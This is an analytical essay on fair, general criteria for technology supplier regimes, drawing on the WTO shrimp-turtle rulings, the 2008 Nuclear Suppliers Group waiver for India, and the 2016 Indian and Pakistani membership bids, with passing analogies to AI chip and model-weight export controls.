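Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles that get caught in their nets. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape, or to limit how long they towed their nets. Section 609, a 1989 law, extended the policy abroad by banning shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified. A country could be certified if its fishing posed no threat to turtles, or if its rules and its rate of accidental turtle catches were comparable to American ones. The ban exempted farmed shrimp and shrimp from waters without turtles. India, Pakistan, Malaysia and Thailand filed a joint complaint against the ban.

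In its October 1998 US–Shrimp ruling, the WTO Appellate Body accepted the law's general design. GATT Article XX lets members restrict trade to conserve exhaustible natural resources, and the judges found that the ban served to protect turtles. But Article XX also forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", and the judges held that a good purpose does not by itself satisfy that test.

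The United States failed the test because of how officials had applied the law. The statute asked for a "comparable" programme, but in practice exporting countries had to adopt essentially the same one as the United States. American negotiators had also concluded a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas while making no serious effort to negotiate with the Asian complainants. *Understanding the WTO*, the organisation's guide, adds that the United States gave countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, technical and financial help and more time to adapt, but did not give the four Asian countries the same.

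In 1999 the State Department revised its guidelines to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness. Malaysia challenged the new version and lost in 2001. According to an account published by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, the judges saw an important difference between demanding essentially the same programme and demanding one "comparable in effectiveness", which gives the exporting country some latitude. The new guidelines also allowed imports of shrimp caught with excluder devices in uncertified countries. Individual trawler owners could therefore qualify even if their country did not, much as a well-guarded computer centre in a distrusted country could obtain a licence under the 1996 computer rule.

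Malaysia also argued that the United States had to conclude a treaty, not just negotiate, before imposing a ban. Otherwise any member could offer talks on its own standards, wait for them to fail and impose the standards anyway. The objection is serious because the result leaves a powerful importer in charge of the rules. The WTO Appellate Body answered that a duty to reach agreement would give every negotiating partner a veto. It held that the United States owed the Asian countries an effort comparable to the one it had made in the Americas, and that its part in regional meetings between 1998 and 2000 was enough.

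Under the same reasoning, outsiders who complain about the NSG's conditions would get only part of what they want. Suppliers would have to negotiate with all of them, and about as seriously with each, but would not need their consent.

### Why the rulings do not bind export controls

GATT's ordinary rules cover exports as well as imports. Article XI prohibits most export restrictions, and the most-favoured-nation rule applies to export formalities, so a WTO panel could in principle examine a licensing rule that treats Thailand worse than Japan.

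The security exception in Article XXI removes much of that exposure. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to fissionable materials, or to traffic in arms or in supplies for a military establishment, or if the member takes it during a war or another emergency in international relations. Unlike Article XX, Article XXI does not ban arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, so the test that the United States failed in the shrimp case does not apply.

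Governments disagree about how far a panel may review such claims. The United States has long maintained that each member judges its own security interests. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it. AI chips for a commercial data centre in Thailand fit the exception less easily than uranium does. But a complainant might gain little by winning. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a losing government can block a panel's ruling by appealing it. China nevertheless opened a WTO complaint against American chip controls in December 2022.

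A government that wants to join the NSG has even less legal recourse. The group is informal and has no tribunal, and refusing a government membership does not in itself restrict trade. The applicant could complain only about individual members' refusals of particular exports, and fissionable material is the first item in the security exception. The tariff ruling would not help much either, because the judges were interpreting a clause about tariff cuts for developing countries.

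### Using the rulings as tests of design

A supplier can still choose to apply this reasoning. The American computer tiers of 1996 would have fared badly under the tariff ruling because their criteria were unpublished. Section 5(k), which required "comparable" export restrictions, was closer to what the judges accepted in the shrimp case. The NSG's membership factors also leave some room to judge by results, because they allow an "equivalent" agreement in place of the NPT. The shrimp rulings suggest judging such an agreement by whether it has the same effect as the NPT, rather than the same text.

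The analogy has limits because the EU can withdraw a tariff cut from a country that turns out not to deserve it, but a supplier cannot take back enrichment know-how or a copied file of model weights. It is also easier to count tonnes of CFCs than to judge a government's intentions. A supplier of dangerous technology may therefore reasonably ask for a longer record of good conduct or keep some of its evidence secret, but these differences hardly justify publishing no criteria.

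The rulings also do not require a supplier to give up lists. The judges objected to a list that no other country could join and that had no stated criteria. A list of states that had passed a published test would have been much easier to defend.

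## The exemption for India, 1992 to 2011

When the NSG exempted India from its full-scope safeguards condition in September 2008, the members did not write down what Pakistan or Israel would have to do to get the same treatment.

### The rule of 1992

The condition began in American law with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which Congress passed after India's 1974 test. The act required any state that wanted American nuclear technology to accept full-scope safeguards first. American companies had held nearly 90% of the market for reactor exports until the test, but French and West German rivals were offering enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce bomb material, to win orders (Warburg 2012, *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads*). A strict rule that bound only American sellers would have given those rivals more business. The United States persuaded the other suppliers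 to adopt the same rule in 1992, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The India Nuclear Deal* (2007).

The 1992 rule had two exceptions. A member could still honour a contract signed before 3 April 1992 or, if it joined later, before the date it joined. It could also supply what an inspected reactor needed to run safely.

India, Israel and Pakistan could no longer buy reactors or fuel from members, apart from these exceptions. But the rule was more than a disguised list of those three states, because even a state with nuclear weapons could meet its condition by giving them up. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, accepted full inspection and joined the NSG itself in 1995.

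Joining the group is separate from buying from its members. The members settled the five membership factors at a meeting in Aspen in 2001, according to *India and NSG*, an analysis from the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi. India has difficulty with the fourth factor, which concerns the NPT or an equivalent agreement and also calls for full-scope safeguards "as appropriate". But the group's procedure does not require a candidate to meet every factor, so members can admit a state that fails one.

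According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence*, Israel declared in August 2004 that it would follow the guidelines, and India and Pakistan did so in May 2016.

### From the summit to the waiver

President George W. Bush wanted India as a partner, partly as a democratic counterweight to China and partly because the attacks of September 2001 had made allies in South Asia more valuable. Warburg found that few of the American strategists behind the policy argued that it would do much for non-proliferation.

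On 18 July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed on the outline of a deal in Washington. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA. It would also support the NSG's export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. The United States would change its own law and ask the NSG to change its rule. Indian negotiators refused to promise explicitly not to test again and kept many facilities on the military side, where they would not be inspected. One American negotiator told the Washington Post that the Indians were getting 99% of what they asked for and still pushed for the rest.

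In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which permitted detailed negotiations but set conditions, including an end to nuclear trade if India tested another weapon. The agreement sent to Congress in 2008 did not contain an explicit cut-off. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, assured Congress that the United States would stop supplies after a test, but said that a binding clause would be a "poison pill". She was probably right that the Indian parliament would have rejected such a clause, since Singh governed with a fragile coalition.

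Before the final vote in Congress, the Bush administration needed the consent of all 45 NSG members. Some American lawmakers and Western European members had wanted India to sign and ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, and to accept stronger safeguards. The administration chose not to make its support conditional on these steps, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). Its August 2008 draft of the exemption asked less of India than a March 2006 version. Washington had accepted Indian demands to delete or modify passages that tied trade to India's compliance with its commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2008). The association opposed the deal throughout.

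*In Secret Letter, Tough* (Kessler 2008) reports that when the members first discussed the draft that August, a significant group of them objected. Several wanted to bar sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, widen the inspections and make the exemption depend on the test moratorium. *Indian Membership in the NSG?* (Kimball) names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand among the objectors. China had also hinted that it might block the change, according to *Principles and Proliferation* (World Politics Review).

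The members met again in Vienna from 4 to 6 September. On the second day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement reaffirming India's voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and its support for a treaty to end the production of fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs). It contained little that was new, but reluctant governments could cite it to justify accepting the exemption.

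American pressure seems to have mattered more. In her memoir, Rice describes spending a whole night on the telephone to secure the unanimous decision. A diplomat from a European country that had wanted much stronger conditions said his government had joined the consensus "very reluctantly" and it and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels" (Varadarajan, 2008, *WaPo’s non-news on ENR at the NSG*). The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records only that members adopted the text by consensus. Any one of the 45 members could in theory have stopped the waiver, but would have had to offend both Washington and New Delhi to do so.

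### What the waiver permits

The waiver, which the IAEA circulated as IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, takes note of seven steps that India had taken "voluntarily":

1. deciding to separate its civilian nuclear facilities and declare them to the IAEA;
2. negotiating a safeguards agreement for those facilities, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008;
3. promising to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for the civilian facilities;
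4. not transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lack it;
5. setting up an effective export control system;
6. matching its control lists to the NSG's and promising to adhere to the guidelines;
7. continuing its test moratorium and its readiness to work towards a treaty on fissile material.

Because of these steps, members may sell India items made for nuclear use and dual-use goods, for peaceful purposes in facilities that the IAEA inspects. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology remain subject to the special restraint in the guidelines. Members tell one another at each annual meeting which sales of items made for nuclear use they have approved. The chair also consults India about changes to the guidelines. India therefore got better access to technology without membership, much as COCOM's partners had under section 5(k).

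The waiver's weak point is that nothing in it automatically ends trade if India breaks a commitment, even after a nuclear test. If any member believes circumstances require it, all members meet and act under the guidelines' existing consultation clause. Kimball writes that Japan and several other members made clear they would demand a review if India broke its pledges. Each could stop its own sales, but the group decides by consensus, so a single seller with a large Indian contract could hold up a joint response.

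Most of the seven steps could have become general criteria with light editing. A drafter could have replaced "India" with "a state that was never party to the NPT" and made the voluntary steps mandatory. Pakistan or Israel would then have known how to qualify, and India would have known what it could lose by not meeting the requirements. Instead, the waiver had no procedure for adding another country, like the European Union's tariff list of twelve countries.

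### General conditions that Washington turned down

The administration had such alternatives in front of it. Robert Einhorn, the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation from 1999 to 2001, proposed one after the July 2005 summit. Under the plan in Einhorn, in *Limiting the Damage*, a state outside the NPT could buy civilian nuclear technology, except in the most sensitive fields, if it met six criteria. It would have to:

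- publicly promise neither to test nuclear weapons nor to produce fissile material for them;
- put its civilian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards;
- help to deal with states of proliferation concern;
- enforce export controls of the highest standard;
- act against illicit nuclear trade and share what its investigations found;
- guard its nuclear weapons and materials to the highest standard.

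Einhorn added a cut-off date, so that only states outside the NPT on that date could apply. India, Pakistan and Israel would be eligible to apply, but North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, would not. Without the date, a state could leave the treaty, build weapons and then ask for the same terms. No other state could join the three, just as none could join the nuclear-weapon states, but each of the three could meet the conditions by its own conduct. Einhorn wrote that if India was not ready to stop making fissile material, it could take up the offer later.

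In March 2007, Israel gave NSG members its own proposal, a "nonpaper" (a document that a government can disown) with a dozen criteria for nuclear trade with states outside the NPT. One criterion was full compliance with any earlier nuclear cooperation agreement. Another was strict protection of "all nuclear weapons, nuclear facilities, source material and special nuclear material", although Israel does not confirm having nuclear weapons. Kumar reported in *Israeli proposal could complicate India N-deal* that an Israeli embassy spokesman described the approach as "generic, multi-tiered, criteria-based" and denied that Israel wanted an exemption for itself.

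The choice of criteria nevertheless suited Israel. According to the Washington Post, which revealed the paper, only India and Israel would have qualified, leaving out Pakistan. In *Israel’s Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007), the Arms Control Association doubted that even India would pass. India had used American material, supplied only for peaceful purposes, in its 1974 test, and its relations with Iran raised questions under other criteria. This disagreement shows that much would have depended on who judged the applicants. The association also noted that the paper's criteria did not require a state to ratify the CTBT or stop producing fissile material for weapons.

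The State Department rejected the Israeli idea at once. Its spokesman called the India deal "unique" and said it was not a precedent for any other country, "including Israel". The administration had several reasons to prefer a rule for one country. It wanted a partnership with India, not a policy on states outside the NPT. It also wanted to keep Pakistan out. When Congress asked about Pakistan, officials replied that India had never shared weapons technology, whereas the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had helped the secret programmes of Iran and North Korea. General criteria would have let Pakistan apply again once it had fixed its export controls. Any criteria strict enough to satisfy the sceptics in Vienna would also have included something India refused to do. The administration was also short of time, because Bush's term was ending.

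These were reasonable grounds for wanting a deal with India, but they gave other states no reason to consider it fair. *Why India and Not Israel?*, an Israeli commentary in Watching America (2008), concluded that neither the United States nor the other suppliers had a principled answer to that question. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, objected on more practical grounds in Frontline (2007) that if suppliers make exceptions for friends, different suppliers "will have different friends".

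### Goldschmidt's fourteen criteria

By 2011 the debate had moved from nuclear sales to India to Indian membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). President Obama had announced American support for Indian membership during a visit to India in November 2010. Pierre Goldschmidt, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research organisation, argued in *NSG Membership* (2011) that the exemption had done damage, but that members could repair some of it by setting the same entry conditions for all three states outside the NPT, and he proposed fourteen such conditions.

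| | Condition | Where India, Pakistan and Israel stood in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undertake to follow the NPT articles on not spreading nuclear weapons, on safeguards for exports and on disarmament talks | India had declared that it would; the others could have done so |
| 2 | Make all new nuclear facilities outside existing military sites eligible for IAEA inspection | Possible for all three, but further than India had agreed to go |
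| 3 | Ratify an additional protocol | India had promised one for its civilian facilities; open to the others |
| 4 | Not be in material breach of a safeguards agreement | Within reach of all three |
| 5 | Export controlled items to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they have full-scope safeguards and an additional protocol and are meeting their non-proliferation obligations | Within reach of all three |
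| 6 | Have laws and penalties that carry out both sets of NSG guidelines | India and Israel had committed themselves to the guidelines; Pakistan had tightened its controls after the Khan affair |
| 7 | Share information on refusals to export unlisted goods | Within reach of all three |
| 8 | Sign and ratify the CTBT, with ratification taking effect once the United States and China ratify | Israel had signed; India and Pakistan had not |
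| 9 | Keep a moratorium on tests until the CTBT enters into force | India had one; open to the others |
| 10 | Carry out binding UN Security Council resolutions on proliferation and nuclear terrorism | Within reach of all three |
| 11 | Adhere to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group that coordinates missile exports, and have laws to match | India had promised to adhere; open to the others |
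| 12 | Ratify the convention on protecting nuclear material, as amended in 2005 | Open to all three |
| 13 | Join the 2005 convention against nuclear terrorism | Open to all three |
| 14 | Work in good faith for prompt talks on a treaty banning fissile material production for weapons | India supported a treaty; Pakistan was blocking talks |

Any of the three states could have met all fourteen criteria without giving up any nuclear weapons, although none had done so by 2011. The criteria were much easier for them to meet than a requirement for full-scope safeguards. The list also had no cut-off date and no criterion covering a state's past conduct, so Pakistan could have qualified despite A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling, and India despite its 1974 nuclear test.

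Pakistan and Israel might not have been willing to meet these conditions. The last was probably the hardest for Pakistan, which feared that a production ban would leave it behind India. Israel had signed the CTBT, but the second condition depended on a state saying which of its nuclear sites were military, which would have been awkward for a government that does not admit to having nuclear weapons.

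India objected most openly. Rajiv Nayan, an analyst at IDSA, attacked three conditions as unrealistic: inspection of new facilities, the CTBT and the test moratorium. *Conditions on Indian NSG Membership* (Goldschmidt and Dalton, 2011) answered each point. India could go on developing weapons at its existing military sites. It would not have to ratify the CTBT before the United States and China had done so, and a test by another state in the region could justify withdrawal. An Indian envoy had reaffirmed the moratorium in February 2010.

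The more serious Indian objection concerned equal treatment. Balachandran (2011), in *India's Membership of the NSG*, wrote that the group should not impose on India any obligation that existing non-nuclear-weapon states did not have. Goldschmidt conceded that the present members might not have met all the conditions themselves, but replied that a state which refuses full-scope safeguards can fairly face other demands instead. That is a good answer for the conditions on inspections and exports, but a weaker one for the CTBT, because the list asked India to sign a treaty that the United States and China, two of the group's most powerful members, had signed but not ratified.

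Goldschmidt and Dalton did not expect India to make concessions just to join. They thought the real question was whether the NSG should give a veto over its future decisions to a state that did not share its members' views. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, opposed the criteria, arguing that even demanding ones would let Pakistan and Israel also have both nuclear trade and weapons, and that states which had given up weapons in return for that trade might regret their choice.

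### The American paper of 2011

The Obama administration did not take up Goldschmidt's approach. On 23 May 2011 it gave the other members a confidential "Food for Thought" paper with two options for admitting India. The first was to rewrite the membership factors to "accurately describe" India's position. The second was to treat the factors as considerations rather than mandatory criteria and admit India by consensus based on its record, as The Hindu reported in *It is sure India will place more facilities under IAEA safeguards*.

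The first option would have produced criteria that were general in wording but written to fit India. Such criteria do little to guide decisions about later candidates, unless those candidates happen to resemble India. The second option was more transparent, since it left the factors unchanged and relied on members to make a political decision, which their procedure allowed. But it would also have given Pakistan nothing to work towards.

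American officials argued that India's steps since 2005 showed it was a like-minded partner and that membership would give it more of a stake in the system. Kimball was unconvinced, because India had already promised to follow the guidelines and the group could consult it without admitting it. He also warned that India, as a member, could block any attempt to reopen the 2008 waiver. The paper itself acknowledged that members would need to discuss the matter thoroughly before deciding.

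IDSA preferred the second American option and opposed any new criteria. It believed the calls for criteria came from governments that hoped to impose conditions India would refuse, and from China, which wanted an opening for Pakistan. IDSA advised India to give up its bid rather than accept new criteria, since the waiver already allowed it to trade and membership would bring no specific benefit. Pakistani writers wanted criteria because they might help Pakistan join, which was much the same reason IDSA opposed them. *Fostering nuclear stability in South Asia* (Qutab, 2015) pointed out that if India entered first, it could veto Pakistan's membership permanently.

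At their June 2011 meeting in the Netherlands, the members reported only that they had "discussed the NSG relationship with India", but they also adopted new conditions for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business for the NSG*, Rice had promised Congress in 2008 to seek a ban on such sales to states outside the NPT. A draft from November 2008 required buyers to belong to the treaty and have full-scope safeguards. Because India was the only state outside the NPT to which members could sell nuclear goods, The Hindu's *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver* concluded that these two criteria were "aimed exclusively at India". Within three years of exempting India by name from one rule, the members had restricted it again through another rule that named no country. They had no draft of general commitments for applicants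 outside the NPT until 2016.

### Effects on India, Pakistan and China

Critics predicted that the waiver would let India build more bombs. India has little uranium of its own, and its power reactors and weapons programme both drew on it. Once foreign suppliers could fuel the inspected reactors, India could save its own uranium for weapons. Indian supporters of the deal had said so publicly as early as 2005, and a classified American intelligence assessment agreed, according to Kimball. The waiver did relieve a fuel shortage, as IDSA acknowledged. Critics in Congress cited an estimate that India's uninspected facilities could produce enough material for fifty bombs a year, but this measured capacity and does not show how much additional material India made because of the waiver.

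The administration had replied that the deal would bring 65% of India's reactors under inspection. That was true, but the inspections offered little protection as long as the remaining reactors could supply the weapons programme.

Pakistan used the uranium argument to defend its own production. In January 2010 its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, said that the waiver and the fuel contracts that followed would free Indian material for weapons (Eurasia Review's *Expansion Of NSG* quotes the statement). Kimball thought that Indian membership would make Pakistan even more determined. Pakistan had been competing with India's programme since 1974 and would presumably have continued production without the waiver, but the waiver gave it a better public justification and perhaps a reason to produce faster.

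China's reactor sales to Pakistan test the rule more directly. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it already had a contract to supply two 300-megawatt reactors at Chashma in the Punjab, and the exception for earlier contracts covered them. China reportedly assured the other members that it had agreed to supply no more. In late 2008, soon after India's waiver, it agreed to build two 340-megawatt reactors at the same site. IDSA, which gives the fullest account, considers this a plain violation of the guidelines. China later made a further agreement, which IDSA says was for 1,000-megawatt reactors at Karachi.

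The timing suggests that the waiver made the sale easier to defend, but it probably did not cause the sale. According to Pakistani documents cited by IDSA, China had already offered more reactors in 2007. The documents also show that Pakistan's atomic energy commission hoped the 2008 agreement would help to "unshackle" the country from the NSG's embargo and bring in other suppliers, but none came. IDSA thought that China had a strong reason to want Pakistan inside the group, because China would struggle to fuel the reactors alone when it was short of uranium itself and could not pass on what it had imported.

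The exemption also damaged the NSG's credibility, though this is harder to measure. Goldschmidt complained that India got assurances of fuel supply that no state without nuclear weapons had ever received. Within ten days of the 2005 summit, an Iranian official called the deal a double standard. Western governments were then pressing Iran over its own nuclear programme. Iran would surely have resisted anyway, but the United States was asking other governments to insist on full inspection in Iran while asking them to waive it for India. Einhorn later said that Washington had made it look "as if we were favoring our new best friend".

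India's defenders reply that it kept its nuclear technology from other states even while the NSG was trying to cripple its programme, and that no policy could undo its 1974 nuclear test. Warburg accepts the second point and sees little use in punishing India decades later for joining the nuclear powers late. He considers the opening to India a good idea but the deal a net loss for non-proliferation, because American negotiators conceded key points and got little in return. By 2012 American companies had sold India no reactors, while French and Russian firms had signed contracts there.

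Israel, which had declared its adherence to the guidelines years before either rival, gained nothing from the change and still could not import a power reactor in 2010. That year, an Israeli source told Horner that the suppliers should have adopted the principle of "the harder you try, the more you qualify for" (*Israel States Strong Interest in Nuclear Energy*).

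## The applications of India and Pakistan and the nine commitments, 2016 to 2017

India and Pakistan applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, a week apart. They were the first nuclear-armed states outside the NPT to apply. Over the following year, members tried to agree on general terms for such applicants, which they had avoided doing when they exempted India in 2008.

### Two applications and the Seoul plenary

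Balachandran (2016), in *India and the NSG Membership*, attributes part of India's delay in applying to a formality. An applicant must first tell the IAEA that it follows the NSG's guidelines and ask the agency to publish the letter. India's 2008 letter did not include that request, so India did not count as an adherent. It sent a letter with the request on 9 May 2016 and applied on 12 May, according to the official statement in The Hindu's *Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest* (2016). Pakistan declared its adherence on 18 May and applied the next day.

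The group therefore benefited before it had made any decision, because India and Pakistan had both promised to apply its guidelines to their own exports. Three months before the applications, Hibbs (2016) asked in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* whether a state needed to be a member to make that promise, since Israel had made it without being one. Membership would add a seat in the confidential meetings and a veto.

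India said joining would help it reach its target of 40% non-fossil generating capacity by 2030. This was a weak argument, since the 2008 waiver already let it buy reactors and fuel. Qutab (2019), in *NSG Membership for India and Pakistan*, thinks India mainly wanted status, particularly recognition as a nuclear power on a par with the five that the NPT recognises. Pakistan wanted recognition too, but it also wanted to buy civilian nuclear technology from members, which the group's rules still prevented except for some supplies from China.

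Politics better explains the timing of India's bid. President Obama supported it but was about to leave office, and the Observer Research Foundation (2016), an Indian research institute, expected Prime Minister Narendra Modi to have less leverage by 2018, as an Indian election approached. On 3 June the US secretary of state, John Kerry, wrote to sceptical governments asking them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission". Four days later China's ambassador in Vienna wrote to the group's chair, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, objecting to any formal discussion of the applications. Kimball (2016) quotes both letters in *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*.

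The members held an extra meeting in Vienna on 9 June and their annual plenary in Seoul on 23 and 24 June. Grossi later said that "we came to Seoul thinking that we could take a decision". It is unclear whether the applications were on the agenda. According to Balachandran, the incoming South Korean chair left them off, reportedly under Chinese pressure. The Observer Research Foundation reported that China let India's application onto the agenda on condition that the members took no decision. China said that the entry of particular countries had never been on the agenda.

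The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members discussed participation by states outside the NPT for three hours on the night of 23 June, while Modi was in Tashkent asking President Xi Jinping to judge India's application on its merits. Indian officials told The Hindu that at least 32 governments spoke in India's favour, and diplomats said that members did not discuss Pakistan's case. The group's *Public Statement* (2016) records only that members discussed the "technical, legal and political aspects" of such participation and would continue to do so.

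### China's two steps

India blamed "one country", widely understood to be China, for raising procedural hurdles. China's position was more complex than a refusal, and it changed during the year.

In a June interview published by China's foreign ministry, Wang Qun, the head of its arms control department, called NPT membership "a mandatory standard" for joining the group. Under that standard, India and Pakistan could join only by giving up their nuclear weapons, and there would be nothing to negotiate. By September China was proposing that the members first agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT and only then consider individual applicants.

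In November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set three conditions for the formula in *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016). The formula should be non-discriminatory and apply to every state outside the treaty, it should not harm the group's core value or the non-proliferation regime "with the NPT as its cornerstone", and it should be consistent with customary international law on non-proliferation. The second condition was vague enough that China could have used it to reject almost any formula, including one that the other 47 members accepted. Balachandran thought China might well return to insisting on the NPT if the members seemed likely to admit India but not Pakistan.

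The claim that NPT membership was mandatory does not fit the group's history very well. France helped found the group but did not join the treaty until 1992. Argentina and Brazil entered the group in 1994 and 1996 while still outside the NPT, although both belonged to Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty, which the membership factors accept as an alternative. Balachandran adds that China had not met the factor on adherence when it applied. But Hibbs points out that, since France joined the treaty, every new member had either already belonged to the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards. India and Pakistan could offer neither, so China was raising a real difference between them and those members.

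Indian and Western analysts suspected that China was simply protecting Pakistan. The Atlantic Council's *India and the NSG* argues that Beijing used a debate about procedure to prevent a decision and keep India tied to Pakistan. Qutab calls the Chinese position principled, and notes that China joined the consensus for India's waiver in 2008 and did little in public for Pakistan's application. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Still Split on U.S.-Indian Deal*, China had told other members before the waiver that it would prefer criteria to an exemption for one country. That record suggests that China's preference for criteria was more than a tactic invented for 2016, though it was certainly convenient for China as a friend of Pakistan.

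### The other governments that wanted criteria

Indian government sources told NDTV (2016), an Indian broadcaster, that 38 of the 48 members favoured India's entry and that nine besides China had raised questions about criteria, though these countries did not all want the same thing.

Three of the nine, including Ireland and New Zealand, wanted the group to settle criteria before considering India's membership. The other six, including Brazil and Switzerland, were willing to discuss both at the same time. The Hindu's diplomatic sources divided the sceptics slightly differently, saying that Brazil and Turkey wanted a criteria-based process first, while Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland raised the question of the NPT itself.

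New Zealand gave the fullest explanation of its position. DNA's *New Zealand rekindles India's hopes, but NPT question looms large* reported that its high commissioner in India, Grahame Morton, said after the plenary that his country did not oppose India and wanted a "pathway against which India's application can be properly considered". Indian Weekender's *India-NZ ties knotted around consensus on NSG* reported that the New Zealand foreign ministry later said it would support India "once the Group has agreed objective criteria". Switzerland's president had promised Modi support shortly before the meeting, but diplomats told The Wire that the Swiss were among those in Seoul who questioned making a second exception for India instead of setting criteria for all.

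India's foreign ministry found these positions encouraging, arguing that governments opposed to Indian membership would hardly raise questions of process. This was probably true of New Zealand. Kimball reports that some governments that had publicly supported India also joined China's call for further consultations, which suggests that a few of them were relieved to let China take the blame.

By the next meeting, in Vienna on 11 November, at least twelve members were calling for criteria. *Setback for India As Consensus Eludes NSG Meeting*, a Pakistani newspaper report republished by the research centre CRSS, lists them as China, Turkey, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Italy, Ireland, Switzerland, Austria, New Zealand, Belgium, Brazil and Russia. The list comes from one anonymous source and may include too many countries. Russia's inclusion is still plausible, because a government could support India's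 bid, as Russia did, and also want criteria.

Several members wanted a criterion requiring applicants to sign the test ban treaty (CTBT), diplomats told Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016). The group's guidelines apply to sales to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", and one member's representative told Kimball that admitting India would force the group to reconsider what a nuclear-weapon state was. In 2008 the members had said that the waiver did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state. Leaving India's status open would be harder once India was a member helping to administer the guidelines.

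### Grossi's draft

After the Seoul meeting, the new chair, Song Young-wan of South Korea, asked Grossi to find out what each government would accept. Kerry hoped to secure India's membership by the end of the year, as Williams (2016) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. On 6 December Grossi circulated a revised two-page draft of an "exchange of notes". Under this draft, the chair would write to an applicant outside the NPT asking it to confirm nine commitments, and the applicant would reply in writing. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* printed the text.

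The first three commitments dealt with an applicant's own facilities. The applicant would have to put into force a "clear and strict separation" of its present and future civilian nuclear facilities from all others, give the IAEA a declaration identifying every civilian facility, and have a safeguards agreement covering the declared facilities. The agreement would also cover future civilian facilities that the applicant and the IAEA agreed were eligible, so the applicant would have a say in which new facilities were inspected. Goldschmidt's 2011 proposal was stricter because it would have opened all new facilities outside existing military sites to inspection.

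The fourth commitment was an additional protocol for the civilian facilities, to help inspectors detect any diversion of safeguarded material. Under the fifth, the applicant would promise not to use anything it received directly or indirectly from a member, or anything it made from those imports, in facilities or activities outside safeguards. India's 1974 test is an obvious example of what this promise should prevent.

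Under two of the commitments, the applicant would promise not to conduct any nuclear explosive test and would describe its "intentions, plans, and policies" in support of the CTBT, but it would not have to sign the treaty. The eighth commitment was to support non-proliferation and disarmament by working towards the total elimination of nuclear weapons and promoting peaceful nuclear energy. The ninth was an understanding that the applicant, once admitted, would join a consensus of all the other members on any later application from a state outside the NPT.

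The table compares these commitments with the three states' positions in December 2016. Israel had not applied, so its column shows what it could have done.

| | Commitment | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate civilian facilities from others | Pledged in 2008 and carried out, but with some civilian reactors left uninspected | No formal plan; an official foresaw no difficulty | Possible, but would imply that it had facilities of another kind |
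| 2 | Declare all civilian facilities to the IAEA | Pledged and done | Not done; possible | Possible, with the same awkward implication |
| 3 | Safeguards agreement for civilian facilities | Pledged and done | Partly met, through agreements for individual facilities | Would need to extend its existing site-specific arrangements |
| 4 | Additional protocol for civilian facilities | Pledged and done, in a very limited form | None; possible | None; possible |
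| 5 | Keep imported items out of uninspected facilities | Not a separate pledge, but already a condition of sales under the waiver | No general promise; facilities supplied by China under inspection | Possible |
| 6 | Conduct no nuclear test | Pledged only a unilateral moratorium | Had only a unilateral moratorium | Possible; had signed the CTBT |
| 7 | Describe its policy in support of the CTBT | Not pledged; possible without signing | Possible without signing | Easy, as a signatory |
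| 8 | Support disarmament and peaceful uses | Close to its stated policy | Close to its stated policy | Possible in words |
| 9 | Join a consensus on later applicants outside the NPT | New | New | New |

Pakistan could have met most of the list fairly quickly. Its Chinese-supplied facilities were already under inspection, and it had offered to put future civilian ones under safeguards. It lacked a formal separation plan and an additional protocol. A Pakistani foreign ministry official told Qutab that a plan would pose no problem. A Pakistani contributor to South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, expected the government to accept a protocol if the members consulted openly about the criteria.

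Pakistan also gained because Grossi's nine commitments left out India's 2008 pledge to work towards a treaty on fissile material and its pledge on enrichment and reprocessing technology. In October 2016 Balachandran had expected the treaty to be Pakistan's main obstacle if the members turned India's pledges into general criteria, noting that in December 2012 Pakistan was the only country to vote against a UN resolution calling for such a treaty.

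### Testing the charge against the formula

The Arms Control Association objected that the draft formula would require no non-proliferation commitments from India beyond those of 2008 and would leave Pakistan needing a separate exemption before it could buy anything.

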